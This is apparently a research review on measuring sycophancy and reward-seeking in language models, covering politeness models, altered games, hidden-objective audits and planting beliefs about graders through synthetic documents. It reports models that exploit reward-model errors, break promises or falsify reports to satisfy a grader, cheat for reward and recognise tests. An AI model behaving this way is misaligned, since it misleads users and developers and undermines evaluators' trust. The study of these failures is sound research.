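Bin Tareaf tested for imitation by changing familiar games so that the usual behaviour was no longer the best strategy. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in the altered version the second player gets 40 points for rejecting, and so should refuse any smaller offer. Only one of the twelve models set the correct threshold for accepting offers, and it was the only one with special training in reasoning. Two others moved their thresholds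 part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never showed a threshold.

The equivalent for approval is an audience with unusual tastes, such as the observer in the first table who admires hard bargaining. For the business-plan reviewer, it could be a user who is proud of a plan but says they lose respect for anyone who praises their work. A reviewer that has learned to encourage excited founders will probably praise the plan anyway, while one whose objective includes this user's respect has a reason to withhold praise. A reviewer that withholds praise may only be following what sounds like an instruction, so the researcher should mention the user's tastes as background and not as a request.

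Developers can also produce flattery directly by instructing an assistant to be warm. A reviewer that praises a bad plan because its instructions say "be encouraging" may not be seeking the user's approval. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) is designed to separate the effect of such instructions by giving 13 models the same 4,950 opinionated prompts, first as a generic assistant and then in the role of each of 275 characters. Agreement in the generic version can't come from a character's instructions, although training could have made the model warm in general.

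Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test, which would affect both the public and private versions if both look artificial. Bin Tareaf used two checks that would also suit an audience experiment. He asked models, outside the game, whether they could name the experiment from its instructions, and he ran a version that named the experiment in the prompt. If naming the experiment doesn't change a model's behaviour, recognition is less likely to explain the result. But the name might also have no effect on a model that had already recognised the experiment, so the researcher needs both checks.

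### Combining the two tests

Changing both the opinion and the audience in one experiment shows more than changing either alone. Suppose the business-plan reviewer praises a weak plan 20% of the time when nobody has given an opinion, and 35% when an outside investor likes it. Suppose also that when the user likes it, the rate is 38% in unsigned reviews and 50% in signed ones.

In log-odds, the rise from 20% to 50% is 1.39. The investor's opinion accounts for 0.77 of this, which could be ordinary deference to evidence. Attributing the opinion to the user adds only 0.13 when the review is unsigned. Signing the review adds the remaining 0.49, which a wish for the user's approval would best explain. Kindness is a weaker explanation, because the user reads the review whether or not it is signed.

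The researcher should then repeat the signed and unsigned reviews with a user who dislikes the plan. If signing makes praise less common, the reviewer is adjusting its reviews to what this user would approve of. If signing still makes praise more common, the reviewer probably just writes more warmly under its own name.

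## Estimating the weight on approval from what a model says

Researchers can test whether an audience affects an AI model's behaviour by changing the audience. They can also study the model's wording. If someone says a cake "wasn't terrible", the baker learns something about both the cake and the speaker. Cognitive scientists model such word choices to estimate how much weight a speaker gives to different goals.

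### How a polite remark works

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, describe four imaginary people, who reason about each other:

- The literal listener knows only what words mean. When he hears a remark about his cake, he gives each possible rating a probability in proportion to how true the remark would be of a cake with that rating.
- The first speaker predicts how the literal listener will take each remark. She gives a weight of φ to informing him and 1 − φ to pleasing him.
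- The pragmatic listener knows that speakers do this, and works backwards from the remark to both the quality of the cake and the speaker's φ. If he hears "amazing", the cake may be superb or the speaker may just be nice.
- The second speaker predicts what the pragmatic listener will conclude about the cake and about her. She is the one whose choices the researchers want to explain.

Leaving out a small cost for longer remarks, the second speaker's utility is:

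U(r) = w₁·ln P(q | r) + w₂·E(V | r) + w₃·ln P(φ | r)

Here r is the remark and q is the rating she thinks the cake deserves. P(q | r) is the probability that the pragmatic listener gives to that rating, so the first term rewards informing him. V is what a rating is worth to him, which Yoon and colleagues take to be the rating itself, so the second term rises as his opinion of his cake improves. P(φ | r) is the probability he gives to the mix of goals she wants him to think she has. She chooses a remark by the softmax rule, with sensitivity μ.

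The pleasing term is closer to kindness than to approval-seeking, because it depends on what the listener thinks of his cake, not on what he thinks of the speaker. The appearance term is an image term, like Bénabou and Tirole's, but its weight, w₃, is not quite an approval weight, because the speaker may want to give an impression that the listener dislikes. An agent can also praise users to be liked. This formula would count that approval-seeking as pleasing, so an agent with no weight on appearance might still be seeking approval.

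Simpler models of politeness assume that a speaker has only two goals, to inform and to please. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (2025) explains that these models already predict that a speaker with both goals may call a poem "not bad". Indirect wording alone is therefore weak evidence that a speaker cares about how they appear.

### A one-star cake

Suppose a cake deserves either one star or the maximum of three, and the speaker can call it terrible, not terrible or amazing. Both listeners initially consider the two ratings equally likely. The pragmatic listener also considers the speaker's φ equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1. The sensitivity μ is 4 for both speakers, and the truth values in the table are invented.

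When the literal listener hears "not terrible", he puts the probability of one star at 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 33%, and so expects 2.33 stars. For a first speaker with a φ of 0.5 describing a one-star cake, "not terrible" has a utility of 0.5 × ln(1/3) + 0.5 × 2.33, or 0.62. "Terrible" has a utility of 0.55 and "amazing" −0.05, so she says "not terrible" 55% of the time. A speaker who only wanted to inform would say it 2% of the time, and one who only wanted to please 9% of the time. The pragmatic listener therefore takes "not terrible" as a sign that the cake is bad and the speaker has both goals.

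In this example, the second speaker wants to look like someone with a φ of 0.5. The last two rows show what she says about a one-star cake, with her weights for informing, pleasing and appearance listed in that order.

| | "Terrible" | "Not terrible" | "Amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth value for a one-star cake | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Truth value for a three-star cake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Literal listener's probability of one star | 90% | 33% | 5% |
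| Pragmatic listener's probability of one star | 99.9% | 61% | 27% |
| Pragmatic listener's probability that φ is 0.5 | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| Chosen with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Chosen with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 | 17% | 79% | 4% |

When she puts less weight on informing and more on appearance, her usual remark changes from "terrible" to "not terrible". Her weight on pleasing is the same in both rows, so greater kindness can't explain the change.

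### What people's remarks imply

Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States what Ann would say about Bob's work, such as a poem he had recited. Each participant read 12 scenarios, which combined Ann's real opinion, from zero to three hearts, with her goal of being informative, kind, or both. They could choose "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" or the negation of any of these.

When Ann had both goals, participants chose more negations for bad work. The instructions never mentioned how Ann wanted to look, but only the version of the model with all three terms reproduced this preference. After allowing for its greater flexibility, the data favoured it over the next best version by a factor of at least 50,000. The estimated weights were:

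| Ann's goal | Informing | Pleasing | Appearance | φ she wants to project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| To be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Appearance has its largest weight when Ann only wants to be informative, which is odd. That estimate also depends heavily on which terms the model includes. When Yoon and colleagues removed the pleasing term, the weight on appearance fell from 0.62 to 0.23, even though pleasing has a weight of only 0.02 under this goal. This is probably because the model uses one sensitivity, one cost of negation and one set of word meanings for all three goals. Removing a term that matters when Ann wants to be kind can change those shared values, and therefore the weights under every goal.

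The version without the pleasing term fits worse, so 0.62 is the better of the two estimates. But a researcher studying a language model doesn't know in advance that these three terms are the right ones.

### The same remarks from language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave the same scenarios to language models, with ratings from one to five stars. Each prompt stated the speaker's real opinion and offered the eight remarks in random order. The truth values came from separate prompts, in which the models answered yes or no to whether each remark fitted each rating.

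The researchers then fitted the model by Bayesian inference. They started by treating all combinations of weights as equally plausible, then raised the plausibility of combinations that made the observed choices likely. This gave an estimate and a range of uncertainty for each weight, for φ and for the sensitivity.

The tests covered models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning, low reasoning effort and medium effort. When the prompt gave no goal, φ was higher than with no reasoning by 0.23 at low effort and 0.21 at medium effort. The reasoning models therefore seemed to put more emphasis on looking informative. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models also gave more weight to informing, while Google's showed no significant change in any of the three weights.

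However, each comparison between no reasoning and reasoning used two different models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o and o4-mini), so any other difference between them could have caused the change in φ. The comparison between low and medium effort used the same model, and φ did not differ significantly.

Telling the models what goal to pursue affected them more than it affected people. Telling them to be informative raised the weight on informing and the projected φ. Telling them to make someone feel good lowered both and raised the weight on appearance, but in people, appearance had its lowest weight when Ann wanted to be kind.

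Murthy and colleagues also proposed identifying sycophancy by a high weight on appearance and a low φ, with low weights on informing and pleasing. Such a speaker wants to look kind but cares little about the listener's feelings or the truth. All three model families moved towards this pattern when the prompt told them to make someone feel good rather than to give informative feedback.

This result is hard to interpret, because the models were instructed to be kind, not to look kind. If they had simply followed that instruction, we would expect a high weight on pleasing. One possible explanation is that the two terms are hard to tell apart here, since a speaker who wants to please and one who wants to look purely kind both favour extravagant praise. Neither term depends on the rating the cake really deserves, so only differences between the remarks can separate them, not changes in the quality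 of the cake.

The signature therefore needs checking on models with a known motive, and Murthy and colleagues suggest using models that researchers have deliberately trained to be sycophantic. Another check would be to use unsigned remarks, like the unsigned reviews discussed earlier. If the estimated weight on appearance stayed high when the baker couldn't tell who had written the remark, the estimate would be measuring something other than concern for appearance.

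### During training

Murthy and colleagues also tracked how the weights changed during training on preferences between pairs of answers. They trained two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each of two preference datasets with each of two training methods, which gave eight combinations. One dataset, HH-RLHF, came from people and emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness. The other, UltraFeedback, was synthetic and emphasised following instructions, truthfulness and honesty.

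The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Models trained on HH-RLHF ended with more weight on pleasing, and those trained on UltraFeedback with more on informing. But the starting model seemed to matter more than either the preference dataset or the training method. Qwen kept a higher weight on informing and a lower one on appearance than Llama, whichever dataset it was trained on.

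This fits the earlier evidence that some deference is present before a model learns from ratings. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from the base models, because both starting models had already been trained as assistants. Murthy and colleagues also trained every model further on the preferred answers before the stage they measured, which may have made the models more alike.

### When the weights mislead

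The three weights add up to 1, so each is a share of the total. Choices depend on each weight multiplied by the model's sensitivity, μ, so the same weight can have more influence in one model than in another. Murthy and colleagues estimated an average μ of 3.5 for Anthropic's models, 4.8 for OpenAI's and 6.2 for Google's. A weight of 0.3 on appearance would give a product of about 1.1 for Anthropic's models and 1.9 for Google's.

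A different sensitivity can also produce the same choices as an added motive. In the cake example, a speaker with no concern for appearance can make exactly the same choices about a one-star cake as the speaker who gives appearance a weight of 0.6, if she gives informing a weight of about 0.55 and pleasing about 0.45, and has a sensitivity of about 19.7. Their choices differ for a three-star cake. The first speaker almost always calls it "amazing", while the speaker concerned with appearance does so only 24% of the time and otherwise calls it "not terrible".

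That is one reason to include work of every quality. For simplicity, Yoon and colleagues also assume that the first and second speakers have the same sensitivity. This rules out this particular match, because the listener in the example expects speakers to have a sensitivity of 4. But a language model's choices could easily be more or less consistent than it expects other speakers' choices to be.

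An analyst with the wrong model of the listener can infer a concern for appearance that the speaker doesn't have. Suppose a speaker gives equal weight to informing and pleasing, doesn't care how she looks, and thinks the baker takes her words literally. With a sensitivity of 4, she calls a one-star cake "terrible" 41% of the time, "not terrible" 55% of the time and "amazing" 4% of the time. An analyst who assumes she has the pragmatic listener in mind can fit these choices perfectly, with weights of 0.55 on informing, 0.12 on pleasing and 0.33 on appearance.

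This is a small example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which a mistake about how an agent thinks leads to a mistake about what it wants. More data can sometimes reveal the mistake. Here, the analyst's weights predict that she will call a three-star cake amazing 62% of the time, but she does so 86% of the time.

Murthy and colleagues tested their fitted parameters on choices they had held back. The average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. The fitted model therefore captures something about the choices, but a model with the wrong listener or the wrong terms might also beat randomly drawn parameters.

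Even if the estimated weights fit a model's answers perfectly, they may describe someone else's motives rather than the model's own. Some of the prompts asked what a named speaker would most likely say. A language model that has read many polite conversations could answer well and produce human-like weights, just as a novelist can write lines for a vain character without being vain. Other prompts asked "What should I say?" or "What would you say?", but the main estimates average over all three wordings. The prompts also supplied the opinion, even when it was supposedly the model's own, and no listener was going to react to the remark.

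People in the original experiment were also predicting what Ann would say, so their weights don't directly measure their own concern for appearance. A researcher could first ask the business-plan reviewer for a private rating of each plan, then have it choose a remark to send to the user. The weights would then reflect how the reviewer turns its own opinion into a remark.

### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

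The polite-speech model puts every departure from the best remark down to a single sensitivity. Agents that act over several steps can go wrong in more ways. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and several kinds of error at the same time. With some letters changed, their utility function is:

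U = {m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − d·|X − Y| + n·E} / 10

X and Y are the tokens that the model and its partner earn, respectively, and E is an environmental outcome. The weight on money is m, and a is the share of that weight placed on the partner's earnings. The weight on inequality is d, which is positive if the model dislikes inequality and negative if it likes it. The weight on the environment is n. The absolute values of m, d and n must add up to 1, because choices alone can't determine the scale of the weights.

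Besides sensitivity, the method estimates how much the model discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses at random. A model that contributes little to a shared fund may not care about its partner, or it may have overlooked the contribution's later benefits. The method estimates altruism and planning together, so uncertainty about the model's planning also makes the estimate of its altruism less certain.

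Abels and colleagues applied this method to three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played three games about shared funds, collective risks and shared resources, with scripted partners whose rules were stated in the prompt. They also completed fifteen choice tasks without a strategic partner, ten of them established tests and five new.

Without instructions about what to value, the models valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own in the choice tasks, but gave them almost no weight in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain this gap, because the gap also appeared in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. A wish to look generous might produce it, if the choice tasks are more obviously tests of generosity. But the experiment didn't vary who would see the choices, so we can't separate the effect of such a wish from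 the effects of other differences between the tasks and the games.

The researchers also gave the models 24 sets of priorities to adopt. When models were told to care only about the environment, their estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.95 in the choice tasks, 0.88 in the shared-fund game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game. Either the models followed the instruction less closely in that game or the method estimated their priorities less accurately.

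Estimating preferences and errors together nevertheless predicted held-out choices better than assuming that the models had exactly the priorities in their instructions. A fit from one game also usually predicted the model's choices in the other games at least as accurately as assuming that the model pursued its instructed priorities without error. But Abels and colleagues acknowledge that good prediction doesn't show that only one division between preferences and mistakes fits the choices, and that their utility function limits which motives they can find.

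### Adding approval to the joint model

Their function has no term for approval, so approval-seeking would appear as weight on another term. Suppose an observer admires the model in proportion to what its partner earns, and the model's choices fit a utility of 0.4X + 0.2Y. The 0.2 may be the value the model places on each of its partner's tokens, or on the approval each of those tokens earns it. Adding an approval term would not separate the two effects, because the choices would determine only their sum.

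The researchers would therefore have to vary approval separately from the tokens, for example by hiding some choices from the observer. They would also need a measure of approval that doesn't come from the model's own choices. Since the weights must add up to 1, adding a weight for approval would shrink the others even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. It would be better to report how many tokens the model gives up for one unit of approval, as Abels and colleagues already do for the environment.

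If approval depends on what observers infer about the model's character, the method also needs a model of the observers, like the pragmatic listener. Each round can change the observers' opinion, so the method would have to track that opinion along with the earnings and the number of rounds left. Instructing some models to seek approval, as the researchers did for other priorities, would help show whether the method estimates a higher weight on approval for those models.

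A good opinion can also be useful during a game. Some of the scripted partners copy the model's previous action or punish it for contributing too little, so generosity in one round can earn it more tokens in later rounds. If the model gave up tokens for approval in the final round, when approval can no longer earn it tokens, that would be better evidence that it values approval for its own sake.

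## Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

A business-plan reviewer that writes to please its grader relies on what it believes the grader likes. If a researcher could change only that belief, the reviewer should write different reviews. A reviewer that cares only about accuracy, or one that continues a pattern from its training text, would have no reason to change its reviews. Researchers can't tell these reviewers apart by their ordinary reviews as long as the grader rewards good ones.

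### A model built to please reward models

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, built a model that tries to please its graders. They first taught a language model about errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during RLHF, so that it learned which features these programs supposedly overrate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Afterwards, the model also exploited errors that it had learned about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

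Suppose the reviewer had read that graders overrate rhetorical questions and long titles, and training then rewarded it only for rhetorical questions. It might keep asking them out of habit. But if it also began to write long titles, habit could not explain the change, and a general aim of pleasing graders could.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three discovered the objective. They searched the training data, tried prompts that might reveal it, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that researchers can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

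The experiment shows that a model can learn to pursue whatever it believes graders reward, and that it can get that belief from documents. It can't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers gave the model this objective themselves.

### Why a statement in the prompt is a poor test

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, looked for the same tendency in models that nobody had trained to have it. They mainly studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had access to checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a part of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities. None of these checkpoints had received any safety training.

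The easiest test to run would be to write in the prompt that the grader prefers one style and the user another, then swap the preferences and compare the model's responses. But the model may not believe the prompt, or it may recognise the conflict as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In a few transcripts, models reasoned that the stated grader was a trap and chose the user's preferred style instead.

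Højmark and colleagues tried this version anyway. It worked well on models explicitly instructed to put one party first, and it showed that both an early and a late o3 checkpoint leaned towards the grader. However, it did not consistently show which leaned further. With the statement in the user's message, the grader's lead over users was 56 percentage points in the early checkpoint and 69 in the late one, but its lead over OpenAI's leadership was 50 points in the early checkpoint and 48 in the late one. With the statement in the developer-controlled parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger leads.

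The researchers count this against the method partly because they expected reward-seeking to grow during training, which alone would be a circular reason to prefer a different test. A result with the newer GPT-5.5 is more convincing. With the statement in the user's message, the grader led its two rivals by 19 and 40 points. After the researchers added a short label hinting at a hidden test, it trailed them by 9 and 5 points. Such a label shouldn't reverse whose approval a model seeks, so at least one of these results must be misleading.

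### Planting a belief with documents

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs with a form of further training called synthetic document finetuning. They began with several paragraphs about a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code in a certain style. A language model broke this description into separate facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, academic papers, internal memos and question-and-answer threads. The researchers then trained the model under test to predict the text of these documents, just as base models learn to predict ordinary text.

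After this, the test prompt doesn't need to mention the grader. The model gets a programming task, and any belief it has about the grader must come from memory.

The documents describe only what each party rewards, not how AI models respond. This matters because models can imitate behaviour described in their training documents. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic finetuned models on documents that portrayed Claude, its own AI model, as driven to maximise reward and prone to cheating to get it. If a model cheated more after this training, it might have learned to seek reward, or it might just have been copying the character in the documents.

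Højmark and colleagues based most of their tests on three choices of style in Python code: whether to build a list in one compact expression or a longer loop, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors gracefully or stop at once. In each case, neither option is more correct, so a model has little reason to switch except that someone prefers the other one.

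### Setting the grader against someone else

A model that adopts the grader's favourite style may not be seeking the grader's approval, because it may reason that users probably like that style too and adopt it for them. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and it ruined their first experiments.

Those experiments used documents to change beliefs about one party at a time in models that had been trained to please a particular party. The models shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had read about a fictional European law that required a certain way of building lists. It reasoned that the leadership would insist on complying with the law, so it complied.

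The solution was to give the grader and a rival opposite tastes. The researchers trained two copies of each model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a style and the rival prefers its opposite. In the second copy's documents, the two preferences are the other way round. The rival is either the users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that should matter little, European law. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which the two copies use the style, the measure is:

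gap = log-odds of *p*₁ − log-odds of *p*₂

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues add one imaginary case with the style and one without it to the counts, to avoid infinite values when a copy always or never uses the style.

Under the softmax rule, let B be the log-odds of using the style when nobody's preference matters. Suppose that believing the grader likes the style adds G, believing the rival likes it adds D, and believing that either one prefers the opposite style subtracts the corresponding amount. The first copy then has log-odds of B + G − D and the second has B − G + D, so the gap measures 2(G − D).

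B cancels out, so the gap doesn't depend on how much the model already liked the style, or on any extra attention that both sets of documents draw to it. But because the gap measures only the difference between G and D, it can be zero whether a model cares a great deal about both the grader and its users or ignores both.

### Keeping a promise

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model has to finish a programming task with a tool that it has just promised a supervisor not to use. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished.

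| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's log-odds are 1.90 at 87% and −2.31 at 9%, a gap of about 4.2. The early checkpoint's are −0.41 and −1.15, a gap of about 0.75. Reversing the two parties' preferences therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training, but only by about 2 early on. In the terms used above, G − D rose from 0.37 to 2.1. Neither checkpoint broke its promise more often in the second copy, as a model that put the leadership first would have done.

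The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. In the other copy, the rate fell to 9% once the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint's honesty seems to have depended heavily on who was rewarding it. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest regardless of who was rewarding it.

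They found the same pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The grader's supposed preference had little effect on the early checkpoint but a large effect on the late one.

### Models with known aims

A method that always pointed to the grader could also have produced these results, so Højmark and colleagues tested their method on three model organisms, one trained to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They made all three from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

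To make each model organism, the researchers told the model to act for one party in tasks where the parties' wishes conflicted, and kept only the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this party looked like its own aim, and trained it on the rewritten runs.

On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three organisms. For example, the grader-pleasing organism sided with the grader over users by 81 percentage points in how it built lists. On three other sets of programming tasks, the method was also right about the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing organisms, but it found that the user-pleasing organism slightly favoured the grader over users.

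Højmark and colleagues blame the organism more than the method. The original model already favoured the grader, so training had to overcome that, and it did move the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks. The researchers also consider this organism the weakest of the three. When asked directly whom it tried to please, it named users 82% of the time, whereas the other two named their intended party 99% and 94% of the time.

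The user-pleasing organism's behaviour fits this explanation less well. In new tasks of the kind it had trained on, it acted for users in 72% of 54 cases, while the other two organisms acted for their own party in 67% and 70%. By that measure, it had learned its aim about as well as they had. The method may therefore be better at detecting a change in whom a model favours than at establishing whom it favours overall.

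Another check used versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks where cheating could earn reward. Both had learned to cheat. When the models chose how to build lists, the grader's average lead over its three rivals was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the lead was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version that cheated.

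A model that cheats only out of narrow habit, without any thought of a grader, would have no reason to change how it builds lists, and the documents never mentioned the cheats that these models had learned. Independently of these results, Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had responded more strongly to the training and reasoned more openly about reward. The small effect on Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret, because all the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to another company's model.

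### The trend over training

Højmark and colleagues tested the coding styles on four o3 checkpoints from early to late in training. They made 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three styles and both directions. They ran the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks. Ten of these sets contained a dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, but the researchers scored only the style of the code, not how the model handled the dilemma.

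Averaged over the 14 sets, the grader's lead over each rival was larger in the latest checkpoint than in the earliest, while the gaps between rivals changed much less. The growth was uneven across the sets. On the short Python tasks and the promise task, the probability that the grader's lead had grown was at least 99% for every rival. On one set of ethical dilemmas, the probability that its lead over users had grown was only 17%.

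These probabilities account for randomness in the models' answers, but not for variation between finetuning runs. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. That is reassuring, although any two runs shared more than four-fifths of their documents.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that if later checkpoints followed every party in their documents more closely, all the gaps would have grown. That holds only if the gaps between parties other than the grader started well above zero. Suppose that believing a party likes a style adds 0.6 to the log-odds if the party is the grader, and 0.2 if it is users or the leadership. The gap between the grader and either rival is then 0.8, and the gap between the two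 rivals is zero. If a later checkpoint responds twice as strongly to every party, the grader's gap doubles to 1.6, but the gap between the rivals is still zero. In the paper's summary, the gaps without the grader are close to zero, so the fact that they stay flat is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems.

One version of this explanation is that choices became less random in general, meaning the sensitivity μ rose. If so, the checkpoints' style before they read any documents should also have become more extreme. On the short Python tasks, it became only somewhat more extreme for two of the three styles, so a general rise in μ probably isn't the main cause.

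Memory is harder to rule out as an explanation. When asked directly, all the checkpoints could state the grader's preference, and usually the rival's too. But while programming, the late checkpoint mentioned what it had read more often than the early one did. On the ten sets with dilemmas, it did so in about 11% of the answers with the longest reasoning, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. The grader's lead still grew when Højmark and colleagues counted only answers where the model had recalled a preference correctly, but this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets, and sometimes none.

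When the models recalled a preference in the four original sets of tasks, it was almost always the grader's. A model that remembers what the grader likes but forgets what the leadership likes isn't choosing between them. It may assume that they agree, which would reintroduce belief transfer. The gap may therefore reflect both how readily a model thinks of its grader and how far it sides with the grader against someone else. Either would make the model's behaviour depend on its grader's tastes, but only the second involves knowingly overriding the developer.

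All four checkpoints come from a single training run, so another run might not produce the same trend. The released o3 may also behave differently. It scored lower than the two checkpoints in the simplified tests of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, possibly because safety training removed or masked some of the drive for reward. Safety training doesn't always remove that drive, since gpt-oss-120b, a released model, still favoured the grader by 33 points.

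### Signs of grader awareness inside models

Other research has looked for reasoning about graders in models' writing and internal activity. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story of the task. For example, a model in a fictional negotiation is metagaming if it starts reasoning about how its answer will be scored. According to OpenAI, metagaming became more common over part of o3's capabilities training, in tests of alignment and capabilities as well as in games. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker reported a related increase, with an early checkpoint showing awareness of being evaluated 2% of the time and a late one 20.6%.

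This fits the growth in the grader's lead but is weak evidence for it. The metagaming results come from the same training run, and both of their authors also worked on the study by Højmark and colleagues. Metagaming also isn't the same as reward-seeking, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in nearly the same share of transcripts (30% to 32%).

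*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether some of the published transcripts show metagaming at all. It also quotes the researchers' own caveats: metagaming does no harm in itself, successful cheating stayed very rare in training over the same period, and it may be hard to tell whether such reasoning is terminal or instrumental.

Evidence from Anthropic is more independent because it comes from different models and tools. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of a sample of training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

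In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which covers the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic (2026) reported unspoken awareness of graders in some training environments, especially programming tasks where cheating was a serious risk. Its researchers used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, and checked the results with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity. Most of this awareness looked like a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but in some cases the model seemed to be acting deliberately to satisfy the grader.

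The researchers then altered the model's internal activity to suppress this awareness. Three kinds of behaviour that graders seemed to encourage became less common, and the model earned less reward in training, so its awareness of graders did affect its behaviour. But the effects were mostly on style and presentation, and suppressing the awareness did not produce any flagrant misbehaviour. When the researchers instead made training tasks look more like real use, grader awareness fell only modestly but some of the same habits changed considerably, so something else must also have contributed to those habits.

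Højmark and colleagues treat Anthropic's findings as consistent with theirs, but not as a direct measurement of reward-seeking. Internal evidence of this kind can show that a model represents its grader while it works. Researchers still need a case where the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want to find out whether the model would act against its developer to satisfy the grader.

### Side effects and null results

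Planting a belief requires further training, which slightly changes the model. In the organisms, this weakened the trait under study. They acted for their own party in about 70% of the conflict tasks before the extra training and in 37% to 46% afterwards. They still acted for that party about three times as often as for either of the others. But if the training can weaken a preference that researchers planted, it could also change one that a model picked up by itself.

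A model's aims can also affect which beliefs it acquires. The leadership-pleasing organism read equal amounts about the leadership's preferences and those of European law. When Højmark and colleagues asked it about the law, it answered correctly 27% of the time, but it answered correctly every time when it had read only the documents about the law. In some of the wrong answers, the organism recalled both preferences, reasoned about what the leadership would want it to say, and gave the leadership's preference as the law's.

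It is therefore risky to conclude from a gap near zero that a model doesn't seek reward, because the training may not have instilled the belief, or the model may not have recalled it during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before they got reliable results, and they acknowledge that on a new model they couldn't tell whether a zero gap was real or the result of a poor set-up. A large gap is more informative, though it could also come from some difference between the documents about the grader and those about its rival. The researchers matched the two sets for length, tone and variety, but they can't exclude every such difference.

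*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a separate study of planted beliefs, argues that finetuning on synthetic documents does not protect a model from the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to cheat for reward. It checks planted beliefs in eight ways, including whether they influence other tasks, whether the model infers what they imply, and whether they survive a debate. These checks are stricter than asking the model to repeat what it read. They matter here too, because a model that can recite its grader's preference without acting on it would look indifferent to its grader.

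The method also depends on the model not noticing that someone has tampered with its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues scanned about 80,000 answers for signs of suspicion and found one in which a model considered that what it remembered might be a red herring, but the scan could detect only doubts that the models put into words. In an online discussion of the study, Højmark and colleagues said that more capable models may see through fake documents, and that developers could probably train even current models to spot false beliefs. They have published their documents, so other researchers can repeat the test on open models, though not on the o3 checkpoints.

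### Applying the method to the reviewer

A reader in the same discussion asked whether the method could measure sycophancy. Højmark and colleagues think it could, but have explored this little. For the business-plan reviewer, one set of documents could describe a grader that rewards candour and users who like warm reviews, and the other set could swap these preferences. A reviewer that writes for its grader would be candid in the first copy and warm in the second, while one that writes for its users would do the opposite.

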